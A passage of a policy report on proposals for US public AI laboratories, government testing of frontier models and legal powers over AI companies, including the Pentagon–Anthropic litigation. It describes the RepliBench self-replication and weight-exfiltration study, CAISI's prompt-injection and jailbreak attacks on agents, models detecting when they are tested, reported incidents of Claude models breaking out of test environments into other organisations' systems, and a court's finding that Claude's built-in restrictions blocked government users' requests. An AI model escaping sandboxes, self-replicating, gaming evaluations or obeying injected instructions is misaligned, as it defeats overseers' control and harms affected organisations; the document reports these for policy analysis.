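Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) went further and argued for a complete public alternative in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group. The government would own data centres, organise its data, hire experts and develop models. Companies would continue to operate alongside it, under rules like those for public utilities. For example, a chipmaker might not be allowed to run a cloud service as well.

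Supporters of a government laboratory argue mainly that it would reduce dependence on private companies. A company that is the only supplier of an essential system can raise its price or refuse service because its owner dislikes a policy. Supporters cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. A government with its own models would have an alternative, and staff who had built models could judge contractors' offers. Public researchers could also work on problems that bring in little money, such as veterans' benefits.

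Proponents apply the same reasoning to safety. They argue that companies spend too little on safety research, so public employees and independent researchers should be able to build and test frontier models. If a model turned out to be dangerous, they would want accountable officials to encounter it first, in a classified building.

A month later, Lockwood, who had moved from government supercomputing to the AI industry, published an irritated rebuttal, *A critique of the call for public AI*. He called a parallel government effort to train frontier models "not tractable, full stop". He thought the biggest obstacle was staffing. Sitaraman and Pascal had written of "more affordable mission-driven staff", and Lockwood replied that no such staff exist in AI. He said competitive engineers would have to earn more than the president and would also want a clear mission and a workplace that rewards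 good work. He doubted that government could provide that mission and workplace just by spending more.

Lockwood also asked what would happen to a public data centre when Congress failed to pass a budget. A company would not let expensive chips sit idle for days. During one budget lapse, Lockwood's employer, a contractor, kept paying him.

He is most convincing on training. The Energy Department already gets first-rate supercomputers by working with companies, and much AI software is open for anyone to use, so a public project wouldn't need to own every layer of the technology. His argument about dependence on companies is weaker. He could not think of a major technology company that had withheld an essential product over politics, but a government planning for war has to consider that one might. He also thought companies' facilities were at least as secure as classified ones, which is hard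 to reconcile with Gladstone AI's assessment.

The government's actions since then have been closer to the partnership with industry that Lockwood preferred, and no administration has adopted the full Vanderbilt plan. The group behind that plan has since studied public AI programmes in nine countries, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*.

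### Los Alamos makes its own bid

In *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (August 2026), Los Alamos National Laboratory also asked for "sustained investment" to build "frontier-class AI models for defense and research" using its experimental data, including data from weapons tests. The models would speed up the design and production of weapons and help detect nuclear, biological and cyber threats. The laboratory would also evaluate the safety of AI.

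No company has that data, but the data alone isn't enough to train a frontier model. The United States carried out just over a thousand nuclear tests, whereas a model learns its general abilities from an enormous quantity of ordinary text and code. Los Alamos's Venado machine is also too small to train one. If each of its 2,500 or so AI chips matched an H100, 100 days of training at 40% of maximum speed would provide about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of what was used to train GPT-4. The laboratory also wants newer supercomputers, but it could get most of the benefit by adapting an existing model to its data.

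Its own staff had described something like this nine months earlier. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) proposed an "AI Factory for Defense Science", in which large numbers of AI agents would run on a supercomputer and search for new weapons and weaknesses. The agents would use frontier models, and the paper called for closer partnerships with the companies that make them.

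The argument for the laboratory is based on cost. Six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might find one promising way to attack a code each year, for roughly a million dollars. Agents could produce and test a thousand candidate algorithms for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all would fail, but one success is enough when checking an answer costs little. A rival could do the same, so the laboratory would need to try it to learn what a rival might find. The argument works well for codes but much less well for submarines, which take years to build and test.

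Generous and colleagues also admit that structural, cultural and policy barriers tie the laboratories to old ways of working. They want a separate organisation inside the laboratories, free from those barriers. This request from a laboratory's own AI staff makes the advantages of building on an existing institution look smaller.

Closer ties with companies can strengthen defence research but also make intellectual property theft more damaging, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. In November 2025, officials and members of Congress were still discussing whether to make the kind of national investment Los Alamos wanted, and the laboratory was still asking for it in August 2026.

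### Could a government laboratory hire the right people?

All these plans need people whom the companies also want, and the companies pay much more. The 2025 federal pay limits below and the median pay for software engineers come from Mahmood. The other two figures are the ordinary federal limit multiplied by ratios from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Position | Yearly pay |
| --- | --- |
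| Most federal employees, maximum salary | $195,200 |
| The same employees, maximum with bonuses and awards | $250,600 |
| New PhD at an AI company, often | About $390,000 |
| Median software engineer at a leading AI company | Over $500,000 |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | About $980,000 or more |

The government can exceed its salary cap for a few jobs it declares critical. Federal employees may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which could cost a senior researcher more than the pay cut.

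An FFRDC's staff would not be subject to the salary limits in the table or the rules on selling shares. The law limits how much of a contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse, but that limit is above $600,000. An FFRDC could therefore legally match the median engineer's pay, but usually not a senior researcher's.

NAIL might not have the budget for such salaries, however. The Software Engineering Institute has $130 million for 700 staff, or about $186,000 a person, which has to cover buildings and computers as well as pay. If NAIL had the same budget and paid 100 researchers $500,000 each, it would spend 38% of its money on them, and the rest would have to cover all other staff, buildings and computers. Without a larger budget, permission to pay more would help NAIL hire some very good people only if it stayed much smaller than 700.

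The Federation of American Scientists puts more weight on research freedom. Many leading researchers in industry can't publish their findings or choose to work on basic questions, and some have looked for university jobs at far lower salaries. NAIL could offer them freedom similar to a university's, along with a public purpose. The argument is plausible for researchers who want to understand models, but weaker for those who want to build the biggest ones, since NAIL wouldn't have the computing power.

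Some evidence suggests that technical people will work for the government. The US Tech Force, which the Trump administration announced in December 2025, offers 1,000 places for one or two years and drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Mahmood suggests that Congress could pay a third of each fellow's salary for $50 million, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. But an expression of interest doesn't commit anyone to taking a job, and most agencies need competent software engineers more than frontier researchers.

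CAISI's record is discouraging. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left as director in April 2026, within a week of starting. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found that the office still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

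Higher pay wouldn't have kept Burns in the job. Only a few companies train frontier models, so if working at one of them can disqualify a candidate, the government loses many of the people who know how to train them. Having a contractor run NAIL would give its staff some protection from this, because the White House wouldn't appoint them. But an FFRDC's sponsor must be able to judge its work, and the plan gives that task to CAISI. CAISI is a poor foundation for NAIL because it is a testing office that keeps losing its directors, and the laboratory would be several times its size.

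### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up a similar body in 2023 with £100 million (about $125 million). The Federation of American Scientists puts CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. That estimate exaggerates the gap if it compares CAISI's yearly budget with Britain's starting fund, which was meant to last more than a year.

The institute is part of the British government, not a contractor, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Its job advertisements that year offered up to £145,000, more than half of which was a special allowance on top of a civil service salary. That total is close to the ordinary limit on US federal pay. Britain therefore built a capable team without matching American companies' pay, although British salaries are generally lower and the institute could recruit in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

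Companies have voluntarily let the institute test some models before release. In 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Its RepliBench study, from April 2025, is a good example of what such a laboratory can do. The researchers studied whether an AI agent could copy itself to other computers and keep running without permission. They divided this into four abilities: getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a secure system, starting the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. They then tested five frontier models on 20 groups of tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of groups fell to nine.

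The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Generous and colleagues cite the study as a sign that models have the potential to self-replicate. Both readings are fair. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts on separate tasks may still fail when it has to do them all in a row, but the models lacked only a few specific abilities and were improving quickly.

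The researchers gave existing models tools and observed what the models did, which is the kind of work NAIL would do. They didn't train a frontier model for the study or need access to any model's weights. The study supports the case for a laboratory that examines other people's models, but it also shows how much such a laboratory depends on access to those models.

### What would be left without the companies' models

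A company could refuse access to its models, or the government could cut it off by accident. In June 2026 an export-control order from the Commerce Department, which would sponsor NAIL, effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the market until the end of the month, according to Сизов. The designs would handle such a loss differently.

| Design | Trains frontier models? | What it could do without company models |
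| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI Laboratory | No | Study open models and train small ones |
| CAISI+ | No | Test open and foreign models, with little basis for warnings about unreleased ones |
| Hammond's project | Yes | Compel the companies to cooperate, or train its own |
| Public AI | Yes | Use its own models, if it could build good ones |
| Los Alamos | Wants to | Run its agents on open models and adapt those to weapons data |

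Relying on open-weight models would limit NAIL less than its plan might suggest. Researchers can examine an open-weight model's internals, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later, which they cannot do through a company's ordinary service. A laboratory could learn a great deal about AI from these models, but it could not use them to determine whether a particular American company's newest model was safe.

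Lack of access to companies' models would hurt CAISI+ most. Its emergency role depends on seeing dangerous abilities early, and these are likely to appear first in models that companies are still using only internally. The Federation of American Scientists recognises the problem and wants the White House to study whether the government needs new legal powers to access models for safety tests.

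## Government testing of company models, 2025 to 2026

The government already tests companies' AI models through a small office and a few classified arrangements, but it has no general power to make companies take part. The office, the Commerce Department's CAISI, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name, according to ABC News.

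### CAISI and the companies

CAISI gets $10 million a year. Congress gave its parent agency, NIST, $1.85 billion in total, including $55 million for all AI research and measurement (Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations, 2026, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*). If an employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits and an office, $10 million pays for 40 people, with nothing left for computers. According to ABC News, CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's.

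Nobody in the debate seems to think CAISI has enough resources. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has also been CAISI's acting director since July (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

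CAISI's access to unreleased American models depends on agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, which let the office examine major new models before and after release. In 2025 OpenAI let CAISI test ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI's engineers found two new security flaws and combined them with a way of making the AI follow an attacker's instructions. According to OpenAI, the attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

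That was a good result for a tiny office, and it didn't require training a model. The engineers needed ordinary hacking skills, some experience tricking AI systems, and a company willing to give them access.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI does not need a developer's agreement to test an open-weight model. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

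On the benchmarks that measured ability, the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also compared costs, because DeepSeek had a reputation for being cheap, and found that one American model performed about as well for 35% less on average.

The security tests produced much bigger differences. In one, CAISI gave an AI agent an ordinary job in a simulated office and hid an attacker's instructions in the material it had to read. An agent that followed them might send fraudulent emails, run malicious software or give away the user's passwords. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as those built on the American models. In another test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's most secure model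 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%.

The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to come from an unlucky choice of questions. But CAISI tested only one Chinese developer, so the result doesn't show that Chinese developers are worse at safety in general. CAISI also had a reason to find fault, since the administration's AI Action Plan had asked it to evaluate Chinese models and its parent department promotes exports of American ones. The best protection against bias here is DeepSeek's public weights, which let anyone who doubts the results run similar tests.

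Outsiders can't do that with an unreleased American model, which makes it more important for CAISI to publish its findings, but CAISI has stopped doing so. Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News.

### Classified tests at the national laboratories

Some tests could not be made public because the correct answers are secret. Staff at the weapons laboratories can tell whether a model's advice on designing a nuclear weapon would work, but the company's staff mostly can't, and the law doesn't let them see the information they would need to find out.

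The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees those laboratories, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024. It later gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as those about reactors or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a program that sorts conversations, and reported in August 2025 that the program was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. This division of labour let the government keep its weapons knowledge and the company keep its users' conversations.

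Biology and hacking need less help of this kind because far more of the knowledge is public. In 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of whether a model helps people carry out biology laboratory tasks. That November, the Commerce Department set up a task force on national security testing that included the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and ten national laboratories.

The case for using the existing laboratories is very strong, at least when testing AI models for nuclear risks. The laboratories have isolated computers and experts with security clearances, and a new institution would need years to acquire either.

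### Executive Order 14409

The main federal policy on testing is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

The order's testing provisions cover only models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. The NSA director uses this process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that deceived its developers, would not be covered unless it was also very good at hacking.

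A company that has trained a model unusually good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model counts as covered. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government can choose together. These partners might include a power company or a bank, which would use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems. The company would release the model to the general public later, at a time of its choosing.

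The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, though JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes them as coming before release to the public. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered three would still be within the framework. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and a proposed version with more oversight collapsed two weeks before the signing after companies complained of overregulation. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on their study of Anthropic, and although they were asking a harder question, a month isn't long for a government team that has never seen the model before.

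Every step is voluntary. By its own terms, the order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. If the NSA found a model's abilities alarming, the company could still release it.

In practice a company might hesitate. In the same month, the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market, which gave every other developer a reason to stay on good terms with the government. But the threat of such an order is a poor substitute for a rule, because companies can't know in advance which test results would trigger one.

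Most of the order is about defending computer networks, which helps explain the testing. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software could help an attacker exploit them or help the hospital fix them, so it helps if the hospital gets the model first. The "covered" label identifies the models that call for this head start and was never meant to certify that a model is safe.

The order does not name CAISI or the Energy Department. It mentions NIST, CAISI's parent, only as the office through which the Commerce Department gives its views. CAISI, which had spent two years building relationships with AI companies, therefore got at most a supporting role. If the laboratories' nuclear and biological testing continues, it does so under separate arrangements.

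### The September order and the accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House produced two more documents, which are easy to confuse.

Another executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, and that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Kratsios got 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress. The order doesn't change testing, but it makes federal documents harder to read because "super intelligence" can now refer to simple systems, such as a chatbot that answers questions about passports.

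The other was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of commitments and a page of signatures. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
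2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large firms have long had similar layers, which can catch a good deal of carelessness but are weaker against a risk that the whole company underestimates. Mascellino describes no rule against a company choosing and paying its own auditor, who would then have a reason to be lenient. The accord is also looser than the June order about what counts as a bad result, since it sets no threshold.

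The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that Congress or regulators might one day make its measures binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

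Neither Mascellino's account of the accord nor Stanciuc's of the order includes any role for the national laboratories or any new government research programme. That is a little odd, because the events behind the accord were partly failures of testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Testing whether a model can break into computers is dangerous if the model can get out, and the weapons laboratories already run computers with no outside connection.

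Since then the White House has mostly commissioned reports. A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Its deadline is therefore in early February 2027. Trump has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. In November, ABC News found that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping to the accord.

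### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Senator Josh Hawley welcomed the June order but said he "would go farther" (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). He and Senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill in September 2025 that would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department.

The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the amount used to train GPT-4. Their developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material that could include the code, training data and weights. A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also propose permanent rules to Congress.

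The bill would have the programme develop options for government oversight, including "potential nationalization", if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. It would not give the department power to take over a company. Federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for all AI, so Congress would have to be very careful with the superintelligence clause.

Even under this bill, a company that cooperated fully with testing could still release a model that did badly, unless Congress passed a stricter law. The bill punishes developers for refusing to take part, not for poor results.

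| Measure | Models it covers | Who does the testing | Can a company refuse? | Can a bad result block release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 order | Those the NSA finds very good at hacking | Government security agencies | Yes | No |
| September 2026 accord | The companies' frontier models | The companies and outside auditors | Yes, since it has no legal force | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Those trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP | The Energy Department | No | No |

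A developer can tell before training whether a model will cross the bill's threshold, which is an advantage over the NSA's. But better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, so dangerous models could fall below a fixed threshold within a few years. The NSA measures ability directly, but only after the model exists and only if the company submits it.

The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, according to whether an accident could do serious harm beyond the site, within it or only close by. A framework proposed in November 2026 borrows these categories for AI. One advantage is that more dangerous work would automatically get stricter safeguards. But a nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. Models have no comparable quantity, and the harm from one that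 escapes or that a thief copies has no natural boundary. The categories might work better for the data centre where a company trains or tests a model than for the model itself.

In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are working on a broader draft. According to Roll Call, it would write CAISI into law and add provisions on frontier model safety, but also override many state AI laws. Supporters of testing would have to decide whether a permanent federal office was worth losing state rules, some of which may be stricter.

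### Does the country gain from knowing more?

In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that government testing helps speed up AI, although people who wanted fast AI development used to think it slowed progress. In their view, the armed forces and private companies will hesitate to use the most powerful models until they trust them, so the country that understands its models best will be able to use them most widely. They both work at law schools, and they want more money for NIST and CAISI and for basic research on how AI works. A national commission had called for $32 billion of federal AI research outside defence by fiscal year 2026, and Frazier and Rozenshtein put the actual figure at about a tenth of that.

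The claim about trust is only partly convincing. The House committees that reported in November found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across American business, more than a year after CAISI published its warning about DeepSeek. Many buyers evidently adopt models without waiting for reassurance. Hospitals, banks and armed forces probably care more about it, because they are held responsible when something goes wrong.

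But those users can benefit only from results they can see. A hospital learns nothing from a classified benchmark with a secret threshold, or from an unpublished CAISI report. The government has decent reasons to keep the test questions secret, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to pass. Those reasons don't apply to a short public statement of which model the government tested, for how long and with what general result.

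Secrecy also makes it harder to notice mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, and that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to such a model could be very valuable to a company. It proposes published criteria and independent assessment by existing FFRDCs, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. These already have secure facilities and cleared staff and don't depend on AI companies for money.

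That would be quicker than founding a new laboratory. It would make the assessors independent of the companies, but less so of the government. All the centres on the federation's list work for the Pentagon, and the NSA sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. An Energy Department laboratory might be a better check on the NSA's judgement.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to ABC News. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, and a well-funded tester that can't publish bad news would be worse in one respect than a poorly funded one, because people would be more likely to assume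 that it had found no problems.

The agencies may also lack the staff. CISA has major duties under the June order, but Frazier and Rozenshtein report that it had lost about a third of its workforce, roughly 1,000 people, and planned to hire back little more than 300.

### What testers can learn without training models

Much of CAISI's work resembles car safety testing, in which regulators crash cars they didn't build, measure what happens to the dummies and publish the results. The DeepSeek evaluation and the ChatGPT Agent study both show how much a tester can find out from the outside, and neither required a frontier-scale computer.

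Testing an AI model is less reliable than crash-testing a car, partly because engineers understand the physics of a crash better than the workings of a model, and partly because a model can detect that it is being tested. If a model fails to write a working cyberattack, it may lack the ability, the tester may have prompted it badly, or it may have refused. Developers can check by retraining a copy so that it stops refusing and practises the task, but a tester with access only through the company's ordinary service usually can't. A good result can also mislead, since the model may have seen the questions in training or may behave well because it detects the evaluation. To rule these out, a tester would want access to the training data, earlier versions of the model and its internal workings.

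Companies have begun to provide some view of their models' internal workings. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe an Anthropic method that translates a model's internal calculations into ordinary language and could reveal deception that isn't visible in the model's answers. The method requires a great deal of computing power, and a government tester could use it on a closed model only with the company's help.

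Testers also see only the models that companies show them. Frazier and Rozenshtein want the government to survey the leading developers every quarter about their most capable models, including those used only internally. Survey answers would be less reliable than tests, but CAISI would at least learn which models it had not yet tested.

The government could do this testing without training its own frontier model. Retraining an existing model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power, and the secure cluster of a few hundred chips in the CAISI+ plan would be enough for many such experiments. It would be harder to do without staff who have trained large models, because anyone else will find it difficult to judge whether a company's explanation for a strange result is plausible, or to know which records to ask for. A testing office could manage with a handful of these experienced staff, provided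 it could keep them and the companies gave them the weights.

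## State control of the AI companies: legal powers, secrecy and oversight

When Groves took charge of the bomb project in 1942, no company was making atomic bombs. A president who wanted a Manhattan Project for AI would have to start with companies that already have the researchers, the chips and the best models. In February 2026 the Pentagon tried to force one of them, Anthropic, to change its terms. The lawsuits that followed are the best evidence so far of the government's power over such companies.

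### Contracts, shares and priority orders

The government's mildest way to direct an AI company is to pay it, but a company can turn down a contract, and government contracts are small compared with what AI companies can raise from investors. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, while OpenAI raised about 600 times as much in a single funding round.

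The government can also buy shares. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had awarded but not yet paid. At the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's 2026 funding round, a 10% stake in the company would cost $85 billion, or 17 times what the White House has claimed for the whole Genesis Mission. A stake of that size wouldn't let officials decide what OpenAI trained.

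To make a company do something it hasn't agreed to, the government would probably use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and make a company accept an order it would prefer to refuse. But under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may refuse a customer who won't meet its regular terms of sale or who wants something it doesn't supply. An AI company could argue that it doesn't supply models without the usual limits on their use.

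The Act also lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the government might use this power to reserve so much computing that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would have much the same effect as nationalisation, without the government buying any companies. She thinks a literal reading of the Act allows this, but notes that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

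Congress may narrow this power. A bill to rewrite the Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the government control the general civilian distribution of any material for only one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days. This would give it enough time for one very large training run, but not for a lasting monopoly on chips. The House Financial Services Committee backed the bill 41–0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

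Other parts of the Act are much less coercive. President Biden's 2023 order used it to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act also allows companies to make voluntary agreements that might otherwise break antitrust law, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. AI companies could perhaps use one to share security methods or agree on a pause, with no change of ownership.

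Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority contracts until Congress acted. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*). The administration kept using it after that date. It announced up to $150 million for refineries on 8 October (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), and Trump invoked the Act for oil production later that month (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). The Act therefore seems to be in force, but an AI project that relied on it for several years would need Congress to keep renewing it.

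### Seizure and compensation

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Defense Production Act then let the government requisition property, but the government considered the procedure too slow. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no right to seize the mills, because a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution. The following year Congress let the requisition power expire, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who seized an AI company today would have even less legal authority to rely on than Truman had.

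Congress could nationalise the companies by law, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation", which usually means market value. OpenAI alone would cost about seven times the Manhattan Project's peak-year spending, scaled to today's GDP. The government would acquire computers, patents and model weights, but the researchers could resign immediately.

Congress created a state monopoly on nuclear technology with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Private firms could not own fissile material or, with minor exceptions, the plants that made it, and information about atomic weapons was secret by default, whoever produced it. The monopoly was fairly easy to set up because the government had already paid for the plants and there was no nuclear industry to buy out. Congress still loosened it in 1954 so that companies could build reactors. A similar law for AI would take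 existing businesses from their owners, and the government could not recall the open-weight models that people worldwide have already downloaded.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

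On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created in 2010 to deal with sabotage by adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

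Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had tested Claude for nuclear risks, sent the company stop-work orders. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

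Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, given it no fair chance to respond beforehand, and gone beyond the 2010 law. She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic's limits on military use exist only as contract terms. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models but argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic to supply safe new versions.

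On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, a 2018 act on supply chain security. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulation.

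On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic warns in its petition that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own information systems, including when contractors work on them, but Lin's ruling against the much wider ban still stands.

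Neither court had to decide whether Hegseth could have forced Anthropic to supply an unrestricted model, since he never tried. His actions show that the government can hurt an AI company much more easily than it can direct one. Anthropic could have borne the loss of a $200 million contract, but it gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars as contractors and other customers left. The steel ruling did not help the company either, as Lin rejected its claim that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Existing law seems to protect a company's property better than its business with customers. A government that can't legally seize a company might therefore still frighten it into obedience, as the June export-control order on Anthropic's models also suggested.

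The Pentagon has a reasonable case as well. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. An army can't plan around a tool if it may have to negotiate with the maker over how to use it. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do.

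### The case for a single public project

Some people want to settle who decides by putting AI under public ownership, as the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in 2026. The general argument is that if AI is as powerful as its makers believe, a handful of unelected executives shouldn't decide who gets it and on what terms. The public would also get the profits. A public owner could refuse military uses that a company would accept for money, though the events of February suggest that the present administration would do the opposite.

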